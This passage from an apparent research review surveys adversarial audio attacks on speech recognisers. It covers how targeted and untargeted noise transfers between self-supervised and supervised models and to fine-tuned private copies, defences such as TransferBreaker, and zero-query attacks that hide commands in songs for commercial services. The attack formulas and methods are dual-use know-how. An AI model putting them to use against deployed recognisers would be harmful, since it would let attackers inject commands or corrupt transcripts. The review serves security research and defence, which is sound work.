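| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 2.3% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 2.9% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 86.4% |

UniSpeech-SAT is also related to Wav2Vec2. M-CTC is a multilingual recogniser trained partly on machine-generated transcripts, and the CRDNN combines convolutional and recurrent layers. The targeted scores were 88% and 87% on the two proxies themselves.

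All eight self-supervised models scored far higher than the four models without such pretraining. Those four scored 6% to 7.5%, which may be coincidence, since unrelated English sentences share common words such as "the". The two self-supervised models trained on other kinds of audio, WavLM and the Common Voice version of Wav2Vec2, scored much lower than the six trained only on audiobooks.

The last column shows that the four models without self-supervised pretraining still got most of the words wrong, even though they did not output the attacker's sentence. A WER of 91% for SpeechBrain's Transformer is surprisingly high for noise made on other models. At the same SNR, Olivier and Raj's label-free noise from Wav2Vec2 Base did not harm a similar Transformer. The new attack was much stronger, with two large proxies and 20 times as many steps, which may explain the difference. If the 91% figure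 is right, resistance to targeted transfer does little to protect a service that needs correct transcripts.

#### Louder noise, language models and dropout

Raising the noise to 22 dB, about six times the power, widened the gap between the two groups. The targeted score rose by a median of about 10 points for the eight self-supervised victim models and fell for all four of the others. If the attack had merely been too weak for the supervised models, their scores should have risen too. Olivier and colleagues do not explain why the louder noise also caused fewer errors in the two SpeechBrain models, lowering the Transformer's WER against the true text from 91% to 76%.

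Part of the attack's success came from language models. Most of the self-supervised recognisers used one to choose between likely word sequences, and the attacker's targets were ordinary English sentences. When the attack conveyed a target imperfectly, the language model helped to complete it. Without language models, the attack's scores against the six audiobook-trained victims fell from 50–81% to 40–64%. An operator who adds a language model to reduce everyday errors may therefore make this attack easier.

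Dropout also affected transfer. This training technique switches off a random part of the network at every step, typically a tenth of its values. Experimenters normally disable it when they compute an attack, but Olivier and colleagues left it on, so the perturbation had to work on many slightly different versions of the proxy. They illustrate the effect by tracking the loss on a single recording, where the attack without dropout succeeded faster on the proxy but no longer transferred. This supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion that earlier attacks were overfitted. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Olivier and colleagues found that noise computed with dropout still failed to transfer to or from networks without pretraining.

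### The same network with and without pretraining

The 12 victim models differ in architecture, input and output as well as pretraining, so the main experiment cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. Olivier and colleagues therefore trained Base and Large Wav2Vec2 networks from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. They compared these with pretrained networks of the same design, using a simpler attack with one proxy model and 1,000 steps.

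Their unpretrained networks were inaccurate, with a clean WER of 11.3% for Base and 9.1% for Large. For a fairer comparison, they added a pretrained Base model fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcripts, which had a WER of 11.1%. The two Base models therefore had the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, and both had learned from the same 960 hours of audio. The table gives their character-level targeted scores (one minus CER against the target) for noise from proxies with different weights.

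| Proxy | Pretrained Base victim (11.1% WER) | Unpretrained Base victim (11.3% WER) |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Large, 960 hours of audio | 43.1% | 11.2% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, 60,000 hours | 42.7% | 7.2% |
| HuBERT Large | 53.1% | 6.7% |
| HuBERT XLarge | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| data2vec Base | 23.5% | 5.5% |
| data2vec Large | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, Common Voice | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, unpretrained | about 3% | 19.1% |

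The original caption swaps the proxies and the victims, but the column headings and the discussion in the text make the direction clear.

All seven pretrained proxies did better against the pretrained victim, most of them by a wide margin. The architecture, audio and victim accuracy were the same or nearly the same, so they cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence that self-supervised pretraining itself makes a model more vulnerable to attacks built using another self-supervised model.

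The attack was nevertheless weak. Olivier and colleagues estimate that two random sentences have a CER of 80% to 85%, so a score of 15% to 20% can arise by chance. The scores of 43% are well above that but correspond to very little of the attacker's text. Measured in words, the targeted score on the pretrained victim was zero for every proxy except HuBERT Large, which reached 5.6%, so an attacker who wanted a particular command would have failed.

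Several scores are below the supposed chance level of 15%, possibly because some recordings in this test lasted up to 14 seconds and were longer than their target sentences. Extra characters count as errors, so the score would be lower than for two random sentences of equal length. The true chance level may therefore be below 15%, and comparing scores with each other is more informative than comparing them with that figure.

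The poor training of the unpretrained networks is a more serious limitation. Baevski and colleagues had reported a WER of 3.0% for a Large network trained from scratch, a third of the rate Olivier and colleagues obtained. Olivier and colleagues had no published settings for such training, so they reused those for fine-tuning. A well-trained network might have been easier to attack. The ten-hour model matches the unpretrained one in accuracy, but that does not show how a good supervised Wav2Vec2 would behave.

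#### Whether the proxy also needs pretraining

Olivier and colleagues conclude that an attack transfers only if both the proxy and the victim had self-supervised pretraining. Their evidence is weaker for the proxy. Noise made on the unpretrained Base network scored only 2% to 3% on separately pretrained models, but noise made on the ten-hour Base model, which was pretrained and equally inaccurate, scored only 5% to 13%. The unpretrained network's low accuracy, rather than its lack of pretraining, could therefore explain much of its low score.

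Attacks also transferred better between unpretrained networks than from unpretrained networks to pretrained ones. Noise from the unpretrained Large network scored 19% on the unpretrained Base network and about 3% on pretrained models. Noise from the unpretrained Base network scored 23% on the unpretrained Large one. Olivier and colleagues estimate that this is barely above chance, and the word-level scores were all zero. Still, the pattern suggests that transfer depends partly on whether two models were trained in the same way, and that pretraining does not simply make a model weaker.

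### Good and bad proxies

Scores in the single-proxy tests also depend on which proxy the attacker chooses. The next table gives the range of scores on the other self-supervised models with separate pretraining and 960 hours of transcripts.

| Proxy | Targeted score in characters | Targeted score in words |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large, 60,000 hours | 56–84% | 14–55% |
| HuBERT XLarge, 60,000 hours | 42–57% | 0–29% |
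| Wav2Vec2 Large, 60,000 hours | 37–52% | 1–17% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, 960 hours | 25–47% | 0–8% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours | 24–45% | 0–11% |
| data2vec Large, 960 hours | 16–31% | 0% |
| data2vec Base, 960 hours | 14–25% | 0% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, Common Voice | 8–11% | 0% |

Only HuBERT Large consistently put a substantial part of the attacker's words into the output. The main experiment's much higher scores depended on combining two proxies, running ten times as many steps and using a third model to choose the best perturbation. They also depended on the victims' language models.

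More pretraining audio made Wav2Vec2 Large a better proxy. The version pretrained on 60,000 hours scored 13 to 22 points higher at the character level than the 960-hour version against the data2vec and HuBERT models, though not against Wav2Vec2 Base. The amount of audio cannot fully explain how well a proxy works, because HuBERT Large was a far better proxy than the Wav2Vec2 Large pretrained on the same 60,000 hours.

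Attacks do not always transfer between models that share a pretraining method. Noise made with the Common Voice model hardly affected models trained on audiobooks, even though that model's pretraining objective and architecture matched those of Wav2Vec2 Large. In the opposite direction, noise from the 60,000-hour Wav2Vec2 scored 57% at the character level on the Common Voice model, more than on any of the audiobook models. An attacker therefore needs a good proxy but does not need to know the victim's training audio. The Common Voice model was also less accurate than the others, which may have contributed to its failure as a proxy.

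Studies differ on whether HuBERT or Wav2Vec2 is the better proxy. In Wu and colleagues' tests, noise made with HuBERT harmed Wav2Vec2 more than noise made with Wav2Vec2 harmed HuBERT, as it did here. *Hearing the Unspoken* reports the opposite for its noise generator, which takes the first few seconds of a recording, predicts the next words with a language model and adds three seconds of noise at 20 dB. Noise from a generator trained against Wav2Vec2 Large raised HuBERT Large's WER from 2% to an average of 11.3% over 12 settings, while noise from one trained against HuBERT raised Wav2Vec2's WER to 8.4%. The paper suggests that Wav2Vec2's contrastive training produces weaknesses that other models are more likely to share, but the HuBERT generator was also weaker against its own model.

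These averages understate the errors in the noisy part of each recording, because most of the recording stayed clean. In the strongest setting, HuBERT's median WER within the three noisy seconds was 56%.

### Between Whisper and self-supervised models

Many companies use Whisper or other supervised recognisers, so an attacker would like noise that transfers between self-supervised and supervised models. Nafez and colleagues describe transfer between recognisers as highly dependent on architecture and little studied for large modern systems. The tests from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results, mainly because they used very different kinds of noise.

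#### From Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT to Whisper

The noise in *Hearing the Unspoken* barely affected Whisper small. Whisper's WER on clean audio was about 4%, and the four versions of the attack raised it by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Within the three seconds that contained noise, the median WER was 0% in every setting. One version used a single perturbation for all recordings and had raised HuBERT's WER to 8.5%, so the failure to transfer was not specific to the generator.

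The paper attributes Whisper's resistance to its architecture. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct damaged sound, its input is a spectrogram instead of a raw waveform, and its encoder has access to clean audio on both sides of the noise. These reasons are plausible, but Whisper was the only supervised victim model, and its training also differs from that of the other two. Testing a supervised CTC model would help separate the effects of architecture and training.

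The attack was also fairly weak even on its own proxy, with a WER of 36% at its best setting. The generator has to produce the noise before it receives the speech that the noise will cover. A stronger attack might have worked on Whisper, since the 2022 noise from Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT had disrupted other supervised models.

#### From DeepSpeech2 to Whisper

Adversarial noise made to fool one supervised model can also fool another when the noise is loud. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, used DeepSpeech2 to make the noise and tested it on Whisper large-v3 and the commercial services of Alibaba and iFlytek. They applied three existing targeted attacks to 200 LibriSpeech recordings, but counted any transcript with more than half its characters wrong as a success, whether or not it contained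 the target phrase.

They also tried adding a self-supervised model to the attack. For each target sentence they took a real recording x_t of someone saying it, and added this term to the loss:

L_AR = 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(x_t))

E is a layer of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT or WavLM, and cos is cosine similarity. Minimising the term makes the perturbed recording resemble the target recording in that layer.

| Attack on DeepSpeech2 | SNR | Success on Whisper large-v3 | Success on iFlytek | Success on Alibaba |
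|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.8 dB | 29.5% | 26.0% | 12.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner with added term | 8.8 dB | 60.0% | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Attack designed for playback | 7.6 dB | 38.5% | 36.5% | 22.0% |
| Attack designed for playback, with added term | 8.1 dB | 60.0% | 64.5% | 40.5% |
| FAAG, a faster attack | 15.0 dB | 10.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| FAAG with added term | 13.1 dB | 42.0% | 41.0% | 27.5% |

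The added term roughly doubled the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack on Whisper without making the noise louder. WavLM gave the best results of the three encoders, and its early layers worked better than its late ones. Jin and colleagues argue that early layers represent basic properties of the sound that most recognisers use, while late layers depend more on how a particular model was trained.

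At 8.8 dB, however, the noise has about an eighth of the speech's power, and listeners would hear it clearly. The comparison does not include ordinary noise of equal loudness. Making a recording resemble someone saying another sentence may also act like adding a second speaker, which would confuse many recognisers. The results show that self-supervised features can help an attacker fool supervised recognisers, but they provide little evidence about noise at 30 dB.

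#### From Whisper to Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, with Whisper small as the proxy. Ordinary waveform noise transferred poorly. PGD gave a WER of 61% on Whisper small itself, but PGD and most of the other attacks they tried often left the WER of HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 close to its clean level.

Their own attack transferred much better. It does not add noise to the recording. A WavLM Large encoder E first converts the speech into features, the attacker changes these slightly, and a vocoder V, a network that turns features into sound, generates a new recording:

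x_adv = V(E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖E(x)‖

The attack adjusts the perturbation δ over 50 steps to make Whisper small less likely to output the true transcript. Two further terms in the loss penalise unusual high-frequency sound and unnatural jumps between time steps.

The resulting recordings gave a WER of 75.4% on Whisper small, 53.0% on Whisper large, 42.1% on a Wav2Vec2 CTC model and 39.8% on a HuBERT CTC model. Ten volunteers transcribed the recordings with a WER of only 5.5% and judged 86% of the pairs of clean and altered recordings indistinguishable.

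This is the clearest transfer from Whisper to self-supervised models in these studies, but the attacker searched only among changes to the features of WavLM, a self-supervised encoder closely related to both CTC victims. Some of the shared weakness may therefore come from WavLM, with Whisper only guiding the search. Replacing WavLM with a supervised encoder would test this.

The vocoder could also have caused errors by itself. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the loss that attacks Whisper, Whisper small's WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.8% for clean speech, so regenerating the sound added few errors. They do not give the same figures for HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. SNR is not a meaningful way to compare this attack with the 2022 attack, because a regenerated waveform can differ from the original at almost every sample and still sound the same.

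#### Combining both kinds of proxy

An attacker can also optimise against self-supervised and supervised models at once, as Zhang and colleagues did with HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and S3Tokenizer. Their audible noise disrupted seven other recognisers, including open models such as Qwen3-ASR and commercial services such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe. Because they optimised the noise against all three models together, it is unclear which one was responsible for the transfer.

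Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direction that the proxies' gradients shared. For 30 recordings, noise along that direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for noise in the remaining directions. The shared direction therefore accounted for most of the attack's effect on HuBERT, even though the other proxies included supervised models. But HuBERT was one of the proxies, so this result does not show that the same direction would fool a model the attacker had never used.

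## Attacks that transfer from a public model to its fine-tuned copies

A company that needs a Polish or Arabic speech recogniser usually fine-tunes a public model on its own recordings and keeps the resulting weights private. Nafez and colleagues argue that many organisations rely on this secrecy for protection, but an attacker can still use the original public model as a proxy for the private one.

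Adversarial noise made on a public model might work on its fine-tuned copies for two reasons. Self-supervised pretraining may make attacks transfer more easily between models, as the tests between separately trained models suggest. Or a copy may inherit the weaknesses of the weights it started from, however those weights were trained. For untargeted attacks, the evidence mostly supports inheritance, and copies of supervised models are exposed in much the same way as copies of Wav2Vec2.

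### Shared encoders in 2022

Olivier and Raj compared the two explanations on a small scale in March 2022. They made untargeted noise with PGD at 25 dB (about a three-hundredth of the speech's power) and targeted noise with the Carlini-Wagner attack, then tested both on other models. A low figure in the last column means the attack succeeded.

| Proxy | Victim | Encoder weights | Untargeted: WER against true text | Targeted: WER against attacker's text |
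|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 Base, 100 hours | Same starting point | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 100 hours | Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours | Same starting point | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 Large | Separate | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours | Separate | 37.5% | 62.7% |
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, attention decoder | Identical | 121% | 85.8% |
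| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, attention decoder | Separate | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, attention decoder | Separate | 14.1% | 95.8% |

Shared weights made the largest difference to how well untargeted noise transferred. WER rose to between 37% and 46% when the noise was transferred between Wav2Vec2 models with separate weights, and was about twice as high between models fine-tuned from one encoder. Noise made on one of the two LSTM recognisers completely ruined the other's transcripts, although neither had self-supervised pretraining. That pair is an extreme case, because both recognisers use the same trained encoder and differ only in how they turn its output into text. Fine-tuning changes a model's encoder, so the encoders of fine-tuned copies are similar but not identical.

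With targeted noise, however, almost none of the attacker's sentence transferred from one LSTM recogniser to the other, even with identical encoder weights, whereas roughly half of it transferred between the two Wav2Vec2 Base models. Olivier and Raj took this as a hint that targeted attacks need self-supervised pretraining to transfer. But the first LSTM recogniser used CTC and the second used an attention decoder, while both Wav2Vec2 models used CTC with the same characters. Noise tuned to one output method may not work on another, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

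Shared weights may also matter less for targeted noise. The Wav2Vec2 Base model fine-tuned on 960 hours was about equally vulnerable to targeted noise from its sibling (61.1%) and from the separately trained Large model (62.7%). In contrast, its sibling's untargeted noise did more than twice as much damage as Large's. The targeted noise from Large was around 3 dB louder, which may partly explain why it worked as well as the sibling's.

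### Four public models and their copies

Nafez and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of the ordinary commercial situation, in which a private model is fine-tuned from a public one. They fine-tuned two self-supervised models (Wav2Vec2 XLSR and MMS-1B) and two supervised ones (Whisper medium and Whisper large-v3-turbo) on about 30 hours of volunteer recordings in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, producing twelve private copies, one per model and language. They then computed untargeted noise at 27 dB on each public model and tested it unchanged on the matching copies.

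The average WER of the copies rose from 16.4% on clean speech to 92.6% under attack, and their average CER from 4.3% to 48.3%. The least affected copy, Whisper turbo in Polish, still had a WER of 68%. Averaging the three languages for each model gives the following figures:

| Public model | Pretraining | Copy's WER, clean | Copy's WER under attack | Public model's CER under attack | Copy's CER under attack |
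|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 XLSR | Self-supervised | 18.3% | 100.4% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| MMS-1B | Self-supervised | 15.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% |
| Whisper medium | Supervised | 15.6% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 49.1% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | Supervised | 15.7% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 42.8% |

Wav2Vec2 has the highest average WER, but Whisper medium and MMS-1B have about the same average as each other, and none of the four models gives usable transcripts. The order depends on the language. Wav2Vec2's average is higher than Whisper medium's only because of Portuguese, where their copies had WERs of 110% and 84% respectively. In Polish the two were almost equal, and in Arabic both Whisper copies did slightly worse than the Wav2Vec2 copy. A company would therefore gain little protection from this attack by fine-tuning Whisper instead of a self-supervised model.

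The last two columns may show a difference between the self-supervised models and Whisper. The XLSR copies had 86% of the CER that the same noise caused in the public model, and the MMS copies had 67%. For Whisper medium and turbo, the shares were 58% and 52%. The noise therefore kept more of its effect on copies of the self-supervised models. Pretraining could be the cause, but two other explanations are at least as plausible. Whisper's decoder invents text when it fails, which inflates the public model's error rate. Also, the public XLSR models could already transcribe each language (with a WER of 18.8% in Polish), so the new fine-tuning may have changed them little.

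For the same reason, the experiment does not cover a company that starts from a bare pretrained encoder and trains a new output layer. Olivier and Raj's label-free attack on Wav2Vec2 Base is closer to that case, and it did smaller but still serious damage at 30 dB.

Ordinary noise does not explain the errors. When Nafez and colleagues mixed background chatter into the Polish recordings at 15 dB, the WER of three of the copies rose by only 3 to 10 percentage points, even though the chatter was about 16 times as powerful as the adversarial noise.

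The experiment did not test noise made on MMS against the fine-tuned copies of XLSR. MMS and XLSR are closely related but have separate weights, so this control would have shown how much damage occurs without inherited weights. The 2022 figures suggest that the damage would be substantial but smaller than that from noise made on XLSR itself.

### More fine-tuning hardly helps

Longer fine-tuning did little to protect copies from these attacks in a test by Nafez and colleagues. They fine-tuned Whisper medium and XLSR on 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament, saved each model after 30 hours and then every 100 hours, and attacked each saved version with noise generated using the public model. Accuracy on clean speech kept improving, but the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points between 30 and 1,000 hours, and stayed at around 82%.

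Results were similar for models fine-tuned on very small datasets. Under attack, a copy of Whisper medium fine-tuned on about two and a half hours of Finnish had a word error rate of 96%, and a copy fine-tuned on about as much Vietnamese had one of 94%.

The number of hours of fine-tuning is an imperfect measure of how far a copy's weights have moved from the original's. Fine-tuning normally uses small steps so that the model keeps what it has learned, and a thousand hours of small steps in similar directions may leave most weights near their starting values. A company could move the weights further with larger steps, but would risk losing the accuracy for which it chose the public model.

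### Why the copy fails in the same direction

Nafez and colleagues explain the transfer with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line over the small distance that the noise covers. Write L_b for the public model's loss, L_t for the copy's, and g_b and g_t for the gradients of these losses with respect to the audio samples. The attacker may change each sample by at most ε. The noise that raises the public model's loss fastest pushes every sample to that limit in the direction of the gradient:

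δ ≈ ε · sign(g_b)

Played to the copy, this noise raises the loss by

L_t(x + δ) − L_t(x) ≈ ε · Σ_i g_{t,i} · sign(g_{b,i})

where i runs over the samples. An attacker who had the copy's own weights would use the signs of g_t instead and raise the loss by ε · Σ_i |g_{t,i}|. Dividing the first rise by the second gives the fraction of white-box strength that survives the transfer:

r = Σ_i g_{t,i} · sign(g_{b,i}) / Σ_i |g_{t,i}|

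Suppose the two gradients have the same sign at samples that account for 80% of the copy's total gradient magnitude, and opposite signs at the rest. Then r = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the transferred noise raises the loss 60% as much as white-box noise would. If the signs agree only by chance, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so r is close to zero.

This argument does not depend on how the public model was trained. Fine-tuning starts with g_t equal to g_b, so r starts at 1 and falls only as the copy's gradients diverge in direction from the original's. Separately trained models lack this shared starting point, so their gradients can align only if training has led both to rely on similar patterns in the audio.

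The approximation is limited because a real attack takes 50 steps and follows the curve of the loss, and because a higher loss does not translate directly into more wrong words. Nafez and colleagues describe the transferred attack as nearly as strong as a white-box one, but they give white-box results only for defended private copies, so the true value of r for an undefended copy is unknown.

### What the defence reveals about the cause

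This explanation could be tested by training the copy to withstand only perturbations along the directions it shares with its original. If those directions cause the damage, this training should remove most of it but leave the copy vulnerable to other attacks.

Adversarial fine-tuning, the usual defence, attacks the model in its current state at every training step and then trains it to give the correct transcript for the noisy recording. Nafez and colleagues instead computed the noise on the unchanged public model. They compared the two methods on XLSR, MMS and Whisper medium in all three languages. The average WER under transferred noise was 96% without a defence, 43% with the usual method and 27% with the new one.

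A model trained on one kind of noise can be expected to resist that kind, so white-box attacks on the defended copies of XLSR and Whisper medium in Polish and Portuguese are more informative. Under these attacks, copies trained only on the public model's noise still had WERs of 62% to 70%, whereas copies given the usual training had 54% to 62%. So for both Wav2Vec2 and Whisper, training on the public model's noise had removed the inherited weaknesses but left many others, as predicted.

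#### Holding the representation still

The full defence, called TransferBreaker, adds a penalty for movement inside the encoder:

penalty = (1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

Here h_b(x) is the public encoder's representation of the clean recording, h_t(x + δ) is the copy's representation of the noisy one, and d is the number of values in each. The penalty trains the copy to represent the noisy recording as the public encoder represents the clean one. The public encoder stays fixed, so the copy cannot minimise the penalty by mapping every recording to the same point.

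In the same nine combinations of model and language, the penalty lowered the average WER under attack modestly, from 31.4% to 28.4%. Larger reductions in movement did not always bring larger reductions in WER. In Polish, the penalty cut an estimate of the squared movement in XLSR's representation by 90%, but WER fell by less than two points. In Whisper medium, the movement fell by two-thirds and WER by more than four points. Movement of the representation evidently contributes to the errors, but much of the movement that the penalty removed in XLSR must have been harmless.

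#### Results and cost

The full defence brought average WER under attack down to 27.8% across all twelve copies, compared with 92.6% for ordinary copies and 42.8% for copies given the usual adversarial fine-tuning. The average was 31% for XLSR and 26% to 27% for the other three models.

Accuracy on clean speech was worse, with an average WER of 18.9% compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. XLSR lost the most, going from 18.3% to 22.4%. Each pass through the training data also took about twelve times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. Other attacks with the same noise limit, some designed to transfer well, raised WER by up to 3.6 points more than the attack that produced the 27.8% figure.

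Cleaning the audio first was a poor substitute. The Portuguese copy of Whisper medium still had a WER of 62.5% under attack when the audio first went through an ordinary denoiser. With a diffusion-model purifier, which adds random noise and then removes it together with the attacker's noise, the WER under attack was 54.4%, and the WER on clean speech rose to 29.4%.

### An attacker who copies the defence

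The defence removes the weaknesses that a copy shares with the public model, but an attacker who knows this can switch to a different proxy. Nafez and colleagues simulated an attacker who downloads the same public model, applies the same defence with other recordings (public audiobooks), and uses the resulting model to compute the noise.

Against copies trained only on the public model's noise, with no penalty, this attack gave an average WER of 57% in Polish and Portuguese. TransferBreaker's third component therefore takes half of the training noise from a mixture of gradients, which starts with the public model's and gradually adds the copy's own until the two have equal weight. The full defence reduced WER under this attack to 43.1%, compared with 45.0% for the usual adversarial fine-tuning, so most of TransferBreaker's advantage disappears once the attacker imitates it.

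The next table shows how WER grows with the attacker's knowledge. Each figure is the average for Polish and Portuguese copies with the full defence.

| What the attacker has | Whisper medium | Wav2Vec2 XLSR |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | 23% | 29% |
| The public model and the defence method | 44% | 45% |
| The same, plus the victim's training data | 49% | 49% |
| The victim's own weights | 58% | 58% |

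Two models that start from the same weights and go through the same training evidently share many weaknesses, even when their training recordings differ. The results for the supervised and self-supervised models are almost the same, which again suggests that shared starting weights and training matter more than the type of pretraining.

### Garbled text or a chosen sentence

Nafez and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results do not show whether an attacker can make a private copy output a particular command.

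The best evidence on whether attacks transfer to fine-tuned copies is still the 2022 result in which half of the attacker's words transferred between two Wav2Vec2 models, too few for a reliable command. That attack used the standard Carlini-Wagner search, which stops at the quietest noise that works on the proxy model and so leaves little margin for a different model. The later attack by Olivier, Abdullah and Raj would be the natural one to try on fine-tuned copies, because it made separately trained models transcribe many more of the attacker's words.

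In image research, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes an attacker who has only a public encoder and wants every system built on it to give an answer the attacker chose. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind aimed only to cause errors.

### Tests on commercial services

Researchers have attacked many deployed speech recognisers, but in the tests described here, no target was identified as a fine-tuned copy of a public model. The tests show that commercial services are vulnerable to adversarial audio, but not how much of the risk comes from reusing a public model's weights.

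The earlier attacks relied on querying the service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports a success rate of 100% on services including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, with noise at 14 dB. The method repeatedly changes a recording and checks the service's answer, using around 10,000 queries per recording. It needs no proxy model, so its results don't measure transfer.

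Later attacks do not query the target. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, hid commands such as "open the door" in songs, and services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI transcribed them every time, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB. The four proxy models were small supervised recognisers from Nvidia, so the attack did not depend on self-supervision or a shared pretrained model. However, the search starts from a quiet recording of the spoken command, so audible traces of it may remain, as in the earlier song attack by Chen and colleagues.

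OpenAI's service, one of those four, is close to the case this section covers. Fang and colleagues note that it was running Whisper large-v2, whose weights are public. They treated it as a closed system, but an attacker could have computed white-box noise for it from a downloaded copy of the model.

Untargeted attacks on commercial services have used louder noise or rebuilt the audio. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a tool meant to protect callers from automated eavesdropping. It passes speech through a synthesiser and adds one fixed change to the synthesiser's internal representation. With the supervised DeepSpeech2 as the only proxy, it raised WER from 3–4% to 83–90% on services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. When Zhang and colleagues tried AudioShield at a gentler setting on three services, WER was only 11–17% on one set of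 English recordings and 42–61% on another. Their listeners rated the altered voices 1.7 out of 5 for similarity to the original speaker, so even the gentler setting changes the audio far more than faint noise does.

Of these attacks, only their own, which has three proxies, used a self-supervised model (HuBERT). On recordings of read English, it raised WER from 3.6% to 49.6% on iFlytek, from 3.5% to 20.0% on ByteDance's Doubao service and from 2.2% to 46.1% on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe. Random noise of slightly greater power left all three below 7%. None of the companies says whether its recogniser was built from one of the three proxies, so the attack may have worked better on some services because they were built from a proxy, because they were trained on similar data, or simply because the other services have better models.

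A company that fine-tuned a public model could run the missing test itself by computing adversarial noise on the public model and sending it to its own recogniser.

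## The explanation from shared features

Faint noise that makes one self-supervised recogniser output a chosen sentence often partly works on another with separate weights, but hardly ever on a supervised recogniser. Olivier and colleagues explain this by feature overlap, the extent to which two models rely on the same patterns in the audio. Their argument runs as follows:

- To force a precise output, such as a whole sentence, an attacker has to manipulate many features of the audio.
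- The same noise therefore works on a second model only if that model relies on most of the same features.
- A network can learn to transcribe from many different subsets of the features in speech, so two supervised models may have little in common.
- Predicting hidden audio is a harder task, which pushes a network to learn nearly all the features.
- Self-supervised models therefore overlap more, and precise attacks transfer between them.

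They support the point about subsets by noting that low and high frequencies carry much of the same information, and that people can follow speech with most frequencies filtered out. They tested the claims about precise targets in two small experiments. They did not measure overlap, which they expected to be difficult, and they argue only informally that self-supervised learning increases it.

### Fragile patterns that carry real information

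The argument builds on a theory of adversarial noise in images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that such noise exploits patterns that really do help a classifier, but that people cannot see and a small change can reverse. In their terms, a feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

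E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the energy in one narrow frequency band, suitably scaled, is +1 in every "s" and −1 in every "f", and the permitted noise can shift it by 3. The feature is useful, with ρ = 1, but its worst-case value is 1 − 3 = −2, so an attacker can make it strongly indicate the wrong sound.

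Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, most of the labels looked wrong. A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each true class always received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would get ordinary pictures wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures.

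This would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up some of the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on noise made with one network. Attacks made with that network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the noise.

Some adversarial perturbations do not transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues mention examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new classifier also learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. The early attacks on DeepSpeech may have failed to transfer because they exploited such bugs. If so, the failures are weak evidence about how many features the models shared. All this evidence comes from image classifiers, so applying it to speech is an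 assumption.

### Experiments with more and less precise targets

In their first experiment, Olivier and colleagues made a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 image classifiers more demanding by specifying the top k answers in order, for example "car", then "bird", then "frog", instead of the usual single top answer. They computed the noise on ResNet-18 and tested it on ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family. They used 256 pictures with three repetitions for each k from 1 to 10.

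With k = 1, the attack transferred more than 30% of the time. As k grew, the transfer rate fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance, while success on the proxy stayed above 95%. The rate was the share of the k positions that matched, so the fall does not simply reflect the difficulty of matching all of them at once.

It may, however, reflect smaller margins. The attack assigned random probabilities to the chosen classes and pushed the network's output towards those probabilities. The target is 100% when there is one class, but with ten classes the targets average 29% for the top class and about 2% and 1% for the last two. A slight difference between the networks can swap the order of two classes that close together, even if both networks rely on the same features. Giving the classes equally large gaps at every k would have distinguished between the two explanations.

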